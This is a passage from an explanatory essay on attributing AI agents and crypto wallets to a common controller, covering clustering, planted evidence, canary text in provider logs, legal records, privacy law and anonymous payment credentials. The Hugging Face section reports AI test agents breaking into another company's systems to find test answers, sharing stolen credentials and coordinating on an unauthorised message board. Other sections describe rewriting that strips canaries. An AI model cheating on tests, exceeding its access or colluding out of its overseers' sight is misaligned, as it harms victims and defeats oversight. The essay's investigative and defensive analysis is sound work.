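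Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the exchange Binance, had many more labels. In *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops*, they studied 193,701 addresses that took part in a Binance token giveaway. Their model combined the timing of each address's first payments and activity, the amounts it moved, and the transactions of addresses up to two steps away. Of the addresses the model flagged, 94% had a Sybil label, and it found 92% of all addresses with that label. A commercial clustering method scored 80% and 82% on the same two measures.

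The labels probably make this result look better than it is. Binance staff first used clustering and manual analysis to pick out suspicious addresses, then took back their rewards. An address counted as Sybil if its owner didn't appeal or lost the appeal. Some innocent owners may not have bothered to appeal, and any Sybil address that the staff missed counted as honest. The model may therefore have learned to reproduce the staff's judgment. It also classifies addresses one at a time, so it doesn't show which ones share a controller.

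Results on social media are less impressive. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) combined shared retweets, hashtags and links in nine influence operations that platforms had already identified. They first calculated how much overlap chance would produce, given how active each account was. For example, two pairs of accounts in a Cuban operation had almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74, but chance would produce that much overlap less than 1% of the time for the less active pair and more than 90% of the time for the more active pair.

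The best version had an average AUC of about 0.75. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen account from an operation as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The results ranged from 1.0 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, where the method tended to rank ordinary accounts as more suspicious. The test excluded about half of the accounts in the operations because they had too little activity.

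Combining three traces also added very little. The published results imply that using all three, instead of only the strongest one for each pair, raised the average from about 0.746 to 0.753. Silva and colleagues multiply the probabilities for the three traces. They acknowledge that the traces aren't independent, so the product can rank accounts but isn't a real probability.

The closest test to tracing AI agents to a common controller is *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026). It tests whether attacks on agents run by different teams in one organisation can be linked to one attacker when all the agents' traffic passes through a shared monitoring point. The attacker sends instructions to other people's agents rather than running its own, but linking the sessions is a similar problem. On synthetic data, the sequence of tools the agents used gave an AUC of 0.78,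 writing style 0.71, and timing only 0.56. Combining tool sequence and style gave 0.82, and adding timing did not improve this.

Park and colleagues then made the task harder by requiring the method to recognise one attacker across two writing styles and to separate attackers who shared a style. The AUC for style fell to 0.27, which means wrong pairs usually scored higher than right ones. Tool use alone scored 0.69, but tool use and style together scored only 0.60. An extra trace can therefore make the result worse if its weight no longer suits the data. They recommend using the scores to choose cases for an analyst to review, not to block anyone automatically.

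### Planted evidence

Unrelated pairs can match by coincidence, because they used the same service, or because someone deliberately created the match. In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer attacked computer systems at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Within days, researchers found features in it that they associated with China, Russia and North Korea, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*.

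The strongest clue pointed to the North Korean group Lazarus. It was in the Rich header, a part of a program file that records the tools used to build it. Security Affairs quotes the security firm Kaspersky as finding a 100% match with known Lazarus files and no match with any other file it had. But other evidence didn't fit Lazarus, so Kaspersky checked the header by hand and found that it didn't match the code in the file. On its research site Securelist, the firm concluded that someone had deliberately copied the header from Lazarus malware. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (2025) attributes the attack to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and says that mistakes such as reusing infrastructure exposed the attackers.

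A database of known files can show how rarely a fingerprint appears by coincidence, but not how likely someone is to forge it. The likelihood ratio has to allow for both. If there was a 1% chance that a different attacker would copy the Lazarus header, a match could multiply the odds that Lazarus was responsible by no more than 100, however rare the header was. Attackers are probably most tempted to imitate famous groups, so those groups' best-known fingerprints may deserve the least trust.

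A trace's value as evidence depends largely on who could have created it. Anyone can send ether to a stranger's new address or imitate a stranger's prompts, so a shared first funder or writing style may have nothing to do with the stranger's own actions. A payment back to the funder is better evidence because it requires the wallet's private key, although a thief may have the key.

If a program chains links together, a single planted payment can connect an innocent person to every account in a cluster. Investigators can reduce this risk by never merging two clusters on the basis of a trace that an outsider could have created.

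## How a group of agents is matched to a named controller

Even an accurate cluster is only a list of wallets, accounts and servers. To name its controller, an investigator has to find a member that dealt with a company whose records identify the customer, such as an exchange that checks identities, the host that billed for a server, or the bank that issued a payment card.

Companies rarely give such records to outsiders voluntarily, so investigators often need a legal order. In the United States, police can generally use a subpoena to get a customer's name, address, login times, IP addresses and payment details from a communications or hosting company. They generally need a search warrant from a judge to get the content of messages. A private company can sue unnamed defendants, as Microsoft did over Storm-2139, and ask the court for permission to demand records from others. Any such order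 has to specify something the recipient can look up, such as a card number, or an IP address and a time. A model provider, for example, can't identify who runs a group of agents unless it is told which accounts they use.

One order often leads to another, because the hosting company may have only an email address and a card number, so the investigator then goes to the email provider and the bank. If either is abroad, the request may have to go through that country's authorities, and the recipient may have deleted its logs by the time the request arrives.

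The name may also be less reliable than the cluster it came from. Suppose one false link adds a stranger's five wallets to a cluster of thirty of the agents' wallets. A controller who wants to stay hidden will avoid exchanges that check identities, but the stranger has no reason to. If only one wallet in the cluster leads to an exchange, it may well be the stranger's, even though the stranger owns only a seventh of them. A second identification from a different part of the cluster is a useful check, because a false link is unlikely to produce the same name twice.

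### How card payments exposed the businesses behind spam

An investigator can sometimes get useful records without a legal order by buying something. The computer scientist Stefan Savage told Krebs on Security (2012) that this doesn't require a judge or a police officer, because the purchase record points to the merchant account that received the money.

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), which Savage co-wrote, used this method on 40 programmes that sold medicines or counterfeit software. The programmes paid independent advertisers, including spammers, a commission for bringing in customers. The advertisers used many websites, but each programme handled its customers' payments centrally.

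When someone pays by card, the seller's bank asks the buyer's bank, through the card network, to approve the payment. With this request, the buyer's bank receives a number identifying the seller's bank, an identifier for the merchant account, and the text that will appear on the buyer's statement. McCoy and colleagues persuaded the banks that issued their cards to share these details. They tried to place 676 orders over about two years, and the 429 that succeeded went through 30 banks.

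Most programmes had their own merchant accounts, so a purchase from an unfamiliar website could show which programme was behind it. Two programmes that shared accounts might have the same owner or just use the same payment processor. Rx-Partners and Stimul-cash used the same accounts throughout the study because the owners of Rx-Partners had bought Stimul-cash. Several software programmes shared accounts at a Latvian bank in early 2011 but used different ones at other times, which suggests that they were customers of the same processor. A third pharmacy programme, OXOPharm, used the same accounts as Rx-Partners, but McCoy and colleagues couldn't tell whether the two shared an owner or only a processor.

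Switching banks at the same time was also ambiguous evidence of a common controller. In February 2011, six of the pharmacy programmes moved from one Azerbaijani bank to another. One controller might have ordered the move, but McCoy and colleagues think it more likely that the programmes shared a payment provider.

The purchases identified banks and merchant accounts, but not the people who ran the programmes. The name on a merchant account might not have helped, because some criminal processors register shell companies and run many sellers' payments through them. Still, complaints about an account could stop a seller without anyone identifying the seller. A seller can replace a website's domain name in minutes for a few dollars, but losing a bank could mean hundreds of thousands of dollars in withheld revenue and weeks of work. After a large software company began a campaign of complaints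 in November 2011, card sales of counterfeit software collapsed.

Sellers adapted to the test purchases. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes payment processors that try to block investigators' orders while letting real customers through, using fraud checks and blacklists that they share with each other. Such blocking may have caused some of the 247 failed orders in the 2012 study.

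An investigator should be able to find the wallet of an agent that sells things by making a test purchase. With x402, the investigator may not need to pay, because the seller's server sends the payment address before any money moves. For agents that only buy, an investigator can set up as a seller and see which wallets pay. Naming a wallet's owner still requires a company that knows who the customer is.

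### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct what the agents did and which credentials they touched. But the company did not know which language model the agents used or who was running them, and it reported the attack to the police.

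The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. They broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. OpenAI didn't know this at first, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

A technical report by OpenAI describes how OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered that they were investigating the same incident. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in its research systems, which did not seem related to Hugging Face. The investigation led them to an account at an outside storage service, where the agents had been keeping tools and stolen credentials. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files there and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion.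 Its own investigation had found the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server.

In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) presents the match on the replaced credentials as the moment when OpenAI realised its agents were responsible. OpenAI's report more cautiously describes the match as showing only a possible connection. That caution seems right, because the agents had found some of their Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. The shared storage account was additional evidence, but its credential had leaked too. Only the server name pointed to a particular company, and OpenAI could check it against its own records of the agents' actions.

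Neither company could have solved the case from its own records. They made the connection within four days of the announcement, largely because the controller was also investigating and was willing to call the victim and compare findings, which a malicious controller would not have done.

Much of the evidence pointed to people who were not behind the attack. One agent found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and passed them on to other agents. The storage account belonged to an uninvolved customer of the storage service. The agents also sent traffic through an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company, had left open to anyone. If police had ordered these three companies to name the account holders, they would have got the names of people whose accounts the agents had misused. The storage account still helped to connect the two investigations, because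 an account, like a stolen API key, can link parts of one operation even when its owner is not involved.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of three outside researchers who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board to share credentials and techniques and help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI controlled all the agents, but nobody had told them to work together. OpenAI thinks this behaviour grew out of training in which its models learned to collaborate through an official tool.

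In this case, an investigator who saw hundreds of agents using the same credentials and tools would have been right to infer a common controller but wrong to infer a common plan. In other cases, the investigator could also be wrong about the controller. Agents with different owners could look like one fleet if they traded credentials on a public forum such as Moltbook.

### Planting text for the provider to find

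Chocron and colleagues propose a way to link an agent to an account without waiting for two investigations to meet. An investigator puts distinctive content, called a canary, where the agent will read it. Since the agent passes what it reads to its language model, the canary should then appear in the model provider's logs. The procedure has four steps:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, creates a canary and places it in something the agent will read, for example a reply to its message.
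2. It notes when the agent read the content, then sends the canary and a narrow time window to the model providers.
3. Each provider searches the text that customers sent to its models during that window.
4. The provider returns a ranked list of matching sessions, or acts on the result itself by warning or suspending the customer.

The simplest kind is a lexical canary, an exact string such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19. A long random string will practically never appear in an unrelated session. In the tests, the search found every string that reached the model, but some strings did not reach it because many agents shorten or summarise web pages first. When a language model summarised the pages, the best-placed strings still got through more than 60% of the time. A controller who rewords everything the agent reads can remove the string without knowing it is there.

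Semantic canaries are meant to survive rewording because they consist of properties such as a caller's mood or a web page's purpose and layout. Many sessions may share a single property, such as an angry caller, so the investigator secretly picks a combination. The conversation test had 30 properties to choose from, which gives 142,506 possible sets of five. A program then estimates which properties are present in each session, and the provider counts a session as a match if it has enough of the chosen ones.

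Chocron and colleagues tested the method on artificial conversations, real web pages, and an agent solving 15 hacking puzzles. In the table, "reworded" means a program rephrased everything before it reached the model. "Targeted" means the program had the full list of properties, but no record of which five the investigator had picked, and rewrote any it found.

| Setting | Properties needed, out of 5 | Found | Found if reworded | Found if targeted | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
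|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking puzzles | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting worked best on conversations, probably because a short message shows each property in only one or two places, while a web page repeats its purpose in headings, menus and text. With nine properties instead of five, conversations were harder to disguise, and the provider still found 84.7% of them. The rewriting also had a drawback for the controller, because it removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages. In one set of hacking puzzles, it reduced the share the agent solved from 39% to 17%.

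The detection rates for web pages and hacking puzzles may be somewhat too high, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the program more data. The false-match rate for hacking puzzles is imprecise because it comes from only 150 sessions.

False matches are the bigger problem in practice. If 10,000 unrelated conversations fall within the time window, a false-match rate of 1.5% produces 150 wrong matches alongside the right one. A stricter rule that requires six of the nine properties reduces the wrong matches to about 20 but finds only 79% of marked conversations. A single semantic canary can therefore give a provider a list of accounts to examine but can't identify the right one.

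### When several matches point to one account

The published tests match one session at a time, but an investigator could extend the method to a suspected fleet by planting a different canary for each agent. If thirty random strings, each shown to only one agent, all turn up in sessions from one account, the agents almost certainly share that account. The strings must differ because agents can pass text to each other. If the investigator used one string for all thirty, an unrelated agent might pick it up from a forum post and appear to belong to the fleet.

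An unrelated account can match a few semantic canaries by chance, so the number of matches matters. Suppose the false-match rate is 1.5% and an unrelated account has one session in each of the 30 time windows. If the errors are independent, the account has about a 1 in 13,000 chance of matching five or more canaries. A provider with tens of thousands of such accounts should expect a few to do so by accident, but chance would not plausibly explain 29 matches out of 30.

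A busy account with 200 sessions in every window has a 95% chance of matching any given canary by accident, so a reseller or a large company could appear to be running the whole fleet. The provider would have to adjust for the number of sessions or use exact strings, which hardly ever match by accident.

Correctly matching thirty agents to one account shows only that they share it, and the account may belong to a reseller or to someone whose key was stolen. Agents matched to thirty different accounts may still have a common controller, and the provider can check those accounts for shared cards and other identifiers.

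The method requires a model provider that keeps searchable logs, so it doesn't work if the controller runs the model on private hardware. The investigator usually won't know which provider an agent uses and may have to ask all of them. If one refuses to cooperate, its customers remain hidden. The agent also has to read the canary. That is easy to arrange when a scam agent is waiting for a reply, but if the agent chooses its own targets, the investigator has to guess where it will go next. A wrong guess would make the investigator miss a link but wouldn't create a false one.

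Hugging Face might have been able to leave a canary, a file with a unique name, where the agents were searching. Chocron and colleagues did not test this, and it would have worked only if OpenAI had searched the logs of its internal tests as well as its customers' logs.

### Agents that declare who is responsible

Tracing would be much easier if each running agent had a unique identifier, or agent ID, as Chan and colleagues propose. Unlike a login token, an agent ID could link an agent's activity across several services and link helper agents to the agent that created them. A trusted intermediary could keep the owner's name private and disclose it only when necessary, as internet providers do with subscribers' names in criminal investigations.

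Delegation records add a history of who authorised what. Suppose Ana signs a digital permission for an agent to spend $100, and the agent signs one for a helper to spend $10. Anyone who has the chain of permissions can trace the helper's purchase to Ana's key. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, in which no permission can be broader than the one before it. An agent's identity card contains separately signed statements about its developer, code, operator and where it runs, and the agent also signs a log of its actions. Someone who steals the operator's key still can't pretend that a different developer made the agent.

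*InterSAGE* describes a design and leaves performance tests and detailed security proofs for later papers. The design would help Ana show that she had authorised an agent, but it wouldn't stop her from posing as thirty people if she could register thirty operator identities.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI agents would run but identifiable humans would have to own. The A-corp could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. An agent acting for it would present a signed credential, which the other party could check against a national registry in well under a second. Arbel and colleagues compare this to paying by card, where the shop learns that the card is valid but the bank names the cardholder only under legal process.

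The A-corp is meant to solve two problems, which Arbel and colleagues call thin and thick identity. Thin identity means tying an agent's actions to a responsible human, which is much of what tracing is meant to establish. Thick identity means telling agents apart as lasting entities with their own goals, so that the law can penalise the right one. Arbel and colleagues predict that future agents would need money and computing power to pursue their goals, and would therefore share control of a company's assets only with agents that had similar goals. The agents in the Hugging Face case had no property to protect, and they shared credentials with any agent that could read the message board.

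Arbel and colleagues expect the registry to attract honest users, because customers and lenders prefer to deal with someone they can sue. But they don't think voluntary registration would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to check the car's credentials. Some agents would present false credentials, and people buying illegal goods might prefer a seller who can't be identified. Some businesses would avoid checking because it costs money and might reveal something they would have to act on.

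They therefore want the law to make agents register before taking economically significant actions and to make businesses check the credentials of agents they deal with. Businesses that failed to check could share liability for harm those agents cause, and banks could refuse unregistered agents. A narrower version would apply only in areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

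Such rules would make it harder for an undeclared fleet to use banks and other legitimate businesses. They would be less effective against a controller who pays thirty people to act as the legal owners of thirty A-corps. Agents can also avoid the check by passing as humans. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used human users' credentials, so a rule that applied only to declared agents would not have stopped them.

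## What tracing costs in privacy and what anonymous payment would change

Tracing relies on records about everyone, though few people run hidden fleets of agents. An exchange can name a suspicious customer only if it has checked every customer's identity, and a model provider can search its logs for planted text only if it has also kept other people's conversations.

### What the records can expose

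Because x402 payments are public, they can reveal what a person's agent reads and buys. Suppose Ana's agent pays 3 cents to a site that sells reports on drug interactions, then 40 cents to a directory of divorce lawyers. Anyone who knows that the wallet is hers can see both payments, along with every earlier and later one. A neighbour who sells her something just once can learn this by seeing which address paid. The ledger doesn't show which drugs she asked about, but her choice of sellers may still reveal private matters.

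A model provider's logs contain the text sent to and from its models. If Ana's agent posts political comments on a forum under a pseudonym, the provider may store drafts of those comments under the same account as the name on her payment card. Investigators who combine the provider's records with the forum's, or anyone who steals both, can link the pseudonym to her.

Such thefts and leaks have happened. Wiz reports that Moltbook's open database contained 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. It also held the agents' login tokens, so a stranger could have posted as any agent on the site, and a trace of that post would have led to the agent's innocent owner. In May 2025, the exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support staff to copy customer records. The stolen records covered 69,461 people and included home addresses, images of identity documents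 and transaction histories. Customers can't change a date of birth the way they can change a stolen password, and kidnappers have targeted people known to own cryptocurrency. CNPD, Luxembourg's data protection regulator, notes that the files kept for money-laundering checks can include passport copies and, more rarely, data about criminal convictions.

People can also lose access to services because a trace wrongly connects them to somebody else. In August 2022, soon after the United States sanctioned the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, somebody used it to send 0.1 ether to the wallets of many well-known people who hadn't asked for it. The website of Aave, a lending service, then blocked some of the recipients, including the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun, because its screening software treated the payment as a link to the mixer. Aave soon corrected this, but less prominent people might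 have waited longer.

An appeal doesn't always reverse a mistaken account closure. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Google had closed the account of a father who photographed his son's infection for a doctor. Google's software had flagged the picture as child abuse. Police investigated and cleared him, but Google did not restore the account, and he lost his email, photos and phone number. The mistake came from an image scanner, but someone whose account a provider wrongly groups with a fleet would have the same difficulty getting it restored.

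Good figures on mistaken closures are scarce. In 2024, the British Parliament's Treasury Committee published figures from eight banks that had closed over 140,000 small-business accounts in a year, about 2.7% of the total. This count includes closures for any reason, so it is only an upper limit on the number of mistakes.

### What American courts protect

In the United States, police generally need a warrant to intrude on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under the third-party doctrine, people usually lose that expectation for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied this to bank records in *United States v. Miller* in 1976, and lower courts have since extended it to cryptocurrency.

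The Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Richard Gratkowski* (2020) concerned a website that sold child sexual abuse material for bitcoin. Federal agents used an outside service to find a cluster of the site's addresses. They then sent Coinbase a grand jury subpoena, which does not need a judge's approval, for information on every customer who had paid any of them. Gratkowski was one of those customers, and the agents used this information to get a warrant for his house, where they found the material on a hard drive. The court held that he had no privacy interest in Bitcoin's ledger, which anyone can read, or in Coinbase's records, which covered only his transactions and existed because he had chosen to use an exchange.

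The appeals court did not examine whether the cluster was accurate, although the cluster determined whose records the subpoena covered. If a false link had added a bookshop's address to the cluster, Coinbase would have named the bookshop's customers as people who had paid a child-abuse site.

In 2016, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, asked Coinbase for records on every American customer who had made transactions between 2013 and 2015, without suspecting anyone in particular. After Coinbase resisted, the agency limited the request to people with at least $20,000 of one type of transaction in a year, which still covered 14,355 accounts. A judge further cut the list of records Coinbase had to hand over. James Harper, a customer who says he reported all his bitcoin income, sued to make the agency return or destroy his records.

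The First Circuit ruled against Harper in *Harper v. Werfel* (2024), though it accepted that naming the owner of an address opens a "potentially wide window" onto that person's activity on the ledger. The judges considered this ordinary financial information, like the cheques in *Miller*, and noted that Harper could have avoided using an exchange. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, by then called *Harper v. Faulkender* (Farrell 2025, *Justices Let Stand IRS' Summons For Coinbase User's Info*). This left the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning.

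A year later, the Supreme Court protected a different kind of company record in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police looking for a robber had obtained a warrant for Google's location data on every phone near a credit union. Google gave them data on 19 phones and eventually named three users. According to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), the Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining even two hours of such data is a search. The Court compared the data to emails and documents, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. EFF, a digital-rights group that supported the challenge, considers this point one of the most important parts of the ruling.

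*Miller* still stands, so *Chatrie* probably doesn't help somebody in Harper's position. Prompts have a better claim to protection because they are more like documents than cheques. But the lawyer Fallon points out that Pennsylvania's highest court found that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, and a prompt can look much like a search.

Agents could also weaken the reasoning in *Gratkowski* and *Harper*. Both courts relied on payment records being limited and created only when the customer acts. In *Chatrie*, Google logged a phone's location about 720 times a day. An agent that buys data all day could generate as many payment records, and its owner wouldn't approve each payment. This argument appears to be untested, and a judge might find that the owner made a sufficient choice by giving the agent a wallet. Even if the argument succeeded,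 it would protect only the records that companies hold, not the public ledger.

*Chatrie* may also affect searches for canaries, the distinctive text that investigators plant for an agent to read. Like the search in *Chatrie*, these start with everyone in a window and work back to a suspect. The Court left open how much evidence such a search requires and how narrow it must be. Searches for semantic canaries may need closer scrutiny than searches for exact strings, because they also match some strangers' conversations.

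### Europe's conflicting demands

European law protects wallet addresses that American courts do not. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a body of privacy regulators from the EU and its close neighbours, treats a person's public key as personal data if somebody could identify the person from it by means "reasonably likely to be used" (*Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*, 2026). Some respondents to the draft wanted to exclude wallet addresses from the definition altogether, according to an EDPB consultation report (2026), but the final version did not do so.

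By this definition, an analysis firm that clusters people's addresses is probably handling personal data too, and would need a legal basis for it. The guidelines, which are mainly for organisations that put data on blockchains, advise against storing personal data there because nobody can realistically delete it. If a person asks for erasure, the organisation has to delete any outside records that link that person to the ledger (PPC Land, 2026). This protects the person only if nobody else has made the same link. Even if Ana persuaded a shop to delete its record of her address, the analysis firm would still have the address in a cluster.

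Money-laundering law requires companies to keep the kind of link that the guidelines recommend deleting. From 10 July 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) will require companies to keep identification and transaction data for at least five years after a customer leaves. It will also prohibit crypto companies from keeping anonymous accounts or accounts that use privacy coins such as Monero and Zcash, according to an industry handbook quoted by Cointelegraph. Index.vn reports that individuals may still own and privately use these coins. The ban will therefore make the coins harder to exchange through regulated European companies, but no harder to use for direct payments.

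The regulation also gives some protection against false merges. Article 76 bars automated systems from refusing or dropping a customer without "meaningful human intervention" (European Union, 2024). This would cover a bank's decision to close an account but not a model provider's decision to ban a customer, because the rule applies only to businesses with anti-money-laundering duties.

### How far tracing should go

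The investigators' best argument is that agents let one person do harm on a scale that used to require an organisation, and that victims have no remedy if nobody can find that person. Without the exchange's records, the trail in *Gratkowski* would have ended at an address. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) argues on commercial grounds that once software can move money, markets need to know who authorised an action, what limits applied, and how to reconstruct it afterwards. Records can also clear people. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the owner of the misused storage account would have looked much more suspicious if OpenAI hadn't had logs of what its agents did.

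Civil-liberties groups object less to tracing a particular suspect than to collecting everyone's records in advance. Harper, for example, says he had paid his taxes and the agency had no specific reason to suspect him. Thomson Reuters reports that five states supporting him called the request a "warrantless dragnet search". Harper also argued that the agency's copy of his records could be hacked. A public ledger increases the privacy risk because it is permanent. Someone can apply a clustering rule invented in 2035 to payments made today, and a later government may be interested in purchases that are legal now, such as medical or political ones.

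The investigators' argument justifies a specific request, backed by evidence about particular accounts, much better than it justifies keeping all records on every customer. The investigators also assume that companies must know who their customers are to prevent abuse, but cryptographers have spent four decades looking for ways to prevent it without identifying customers.

### Tokens that prove payment but not identity

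David Chaum's blind signatures, published in the early 1980s, let a bank sign a digital coin without seeing its serial number. Real keys have hundreds of digits, but the method also works with tiny numbers, such as a public key of (33, 3) and a private key of 7.

1. The customer picks a serial number, 5, and a random blinding number, 2. She multiplies 5 by 2³, which gives 40, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 7.
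2. She sends the 7 to the bank. The bank takes a dollar from her account and signs by raising 7 to the power of its private key. The remainder after dividing by 33 is 28.
3. She removes the blinding by dividing 28 by 2. The result, 14, is a valid signature on 5, although the bank has never seen the 5.
4. She pays a seller with the pair 5 and 14. Anyone can check that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33.
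5. The seller sends the pair to the bank, which pays the seller and records that somebody has spent number 5, so nobody can spend it twice.

With Chaum's digital cash, the bank knows who withdrew a coin and which seller received one, but can't match the two. The buyer could be anyone who has withdrawn the same kind of coin and might not have spent it yet, so anonymity depends on having many users. Chaum's company, DigiCash, never attracted enough users and went bankrupt in 1998.

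Privacy Pass applies the idea to website access. A user who passes a check, such as a puzzle meant to be hard for bots, receives a batch of blindly signed tokens, each of which lets them skip one later check. A token shows the website that the visitor passed a check somewhere, but not who they are or which other sites they visited. But users can save up tokens or sell them. If a batch contains 30 tokens, someone who passes 1,000 checks gets 30,000, and nothing in the tokens shows that they all went to one person.

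Rate-limited anonymous credentials make hoarding less useful. The user gets one credential containing a secret, with a limit of, say, 100 visits per site per day. For each visit, the user's software computes a tag from the secret, the site, the date and a counter, and proves in zero knowledge that the counter is between 1 and 100. Different tags can't be linked, but a 101st visit would have to reuse a counter, producing a tag that the site has already seen. In October 2025 the internet company Cloudflare proposed credentials of this kind for AI agents. The limit applies to each credential, so someone with 50 of them gets 5,000 visits per site per day. How well the limit works therefore depends on the issuer's rule for who gets a credential.

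### Anonymous credits for language models

In *ZK API Usage Credits* (February 2026), Ethereum researcher Davide Crapis and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin applied similar cryptography to paying for language models. They want a customer to pay once and then make thousands of requests that the provider can't link to the customer or to each other. One commenter gave the example of a person who asks a chatbot about a local restaurant in one conversation and about overthrowing the Iranian government in another. If the provider can't link the two conversations, it can't use the restaurant question to help locate the dissident.

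The system works as follows:

1. The user's software generates a secret number. The user deposits money in a smart contract together with a hash of the secret, and the contract adds the hash to a public list.
2. Each request has a maximum price. The user sends the request with a zero-knowledge proof that the secret behind it is on the list and that enough money remains.
3. The request also carries a one-time tag computed from the secret and the request's number in the sequence.
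4. The provider checks the proof, makes sure that it hasn't seen the tag before, and answers.
5. If the answer costs less than the maximum, the provider signs a refund ticket that the user can count towards later requests.

The proof of remaining balance uses a simple inequality:

(number of earlier requests + 1) × maximum price ≤ deposit + refunds

With a $100 deposit, a maximum price of $1 per request and no refunds, the user can make 100 requests. If each request actually costs 20 cents and the refunds arrive promptly, the user can make 496.

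Someone who uses the same tag for two different requests reveals their secret. With each request, the user sends a point (x, y) on a straight line, where x is computed from the request's text and y = secret + slope × x. The slope depends on the tag, so two requests with the same tag give points on the same line. A single point doesn't reveal the secret, because infinitely many lines pass through it. But if the secret is 7 and the slope is 3, two requests with the same tag could give the points (2, 13) and (5, 22). The provider can then calculate the slope, (22 − 13) ÷ (5 − 2) = 3, and the secret, 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. Anyone who has the secret can take the deposit.

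A second deposit, the policy stake, covers other abuse, such as asking for help with building a weapon. The provider can destroy this stake but can't keep it, so it has no financial reason to accuse innocent users. Each time it destroys a stake, it publishes the tag and may publish its reasons, so outsiders can see how often this happens. The tag isn't supposed to reveal which deposit it belongs to, and the proposal doesn't explain how the contract finds the right one to destroy. A wrongly accused user would also have trouble appealing without giving up anonymity. According to PPC Land's summary, the EDPB expects people to be able to contest a smart contract's automated decision and have a human review it.

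Commenters found other problems. A user could claim their own deposit after using the service but before the provider had been paid, although a delay on withdrawals would probably fix this. In a variant of the design, the user sent an encrypted running total with every request. One commenter, a former Hugging Face engineer, showed in a simulation that the provider could use this total to link all of a user's requests, and Crapis then changed the design. A commenter on *ZK API Usage Credits* also noted that the deposit is public. If the money came from an exchange that checks identities, at least that exchange can tell that the customer uses private AI services.

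The same engineer's main objection, which is harder to fix, is that the provider still sees how long each answer is and how quickly the model starts to respond, which depends partly on the length of the prompt. Over many requests, a program could use these patterns to group requests from the same user. He suggested selling answers only in fixed sizes, such as 256 or 512 tokens, so that more requests look alike, and estimated that this would cost users 20% to 40% more. Fixed sizes wouldn't hide the writing in the prompts, which could also identify a regular user.

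### What 1,000 deposits would look like

Crapis and Buterin's design limits how much each deposit can buy, but not the number of deposits. A controller who makes 1,000 deposits of $100 needs $100,000 but can spend it all on requests, so splitting the money costs little beyond network fees. A policy stake of $50 per deposit would put another $50,000 at risk, but the provider can destroy a stake only after noticing a violation, and each violation exposes only one deposit.

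Outsiders could use the first-funder rule to link the deposits, unless the money came through a mixer or an exchange. Even if they linked the deposits, they wouldn't know which requests they paid for.

With anonymous payment, the provider in a case like the campaigns against Claude would lose the account records and shared payment methods. It would still have the prompts and their timing, and might use the patterns that the engineer described to find a fleet. Those patterns also threaten honest users' privacy, but removing them would help hidden controllers too. A canary would still turn up in the provider's logs, but it would lead to a session that isn't linked to a customer.

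Another option is to issue one credential per verified person instead of one per deposit. The issuer would check identity documents but wouldn't see the requests, which would reach the provider without names. This would limit fleets much more than deposits do, but it would have the same weaknesses as identity checks on people who rent servers.

### Proving that money is clean

Privacy Pools addresses a different objection to anonymous payment, that honest users of a mixer help hide thieves. Buterin and four co-authors described it in 2023, and a version launched on Ethereum in March 2025. It works much like Tornado Cash, but a user who withdraws money also proves that it came from a deposit on a chosen list, without revealing which deposit.

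Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla, Dan and a thief each deposit one ether. A company that screens deposits publishes a list of the four honest ones. Ana can prove that her withdrawal came from one of the four, and a seller who checks the proof knows she isn't spending the stolen ether. The thief can't produce this proof. Ana's anonymity set falls from five to four, but she loses little privacy if most deposits are honest.

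The proof depends on the accuracy of the company's list. The list may include a thief's deposit if the company hasn't yet heard about the theft. If the company wrongly connects Dan to the thief, he can't use the list to withdraw privately. In the current version, he can still withdraw publicly to the address he deposited from, so he loses his privacy but keeps his money. This is less severe than having his account frozen.

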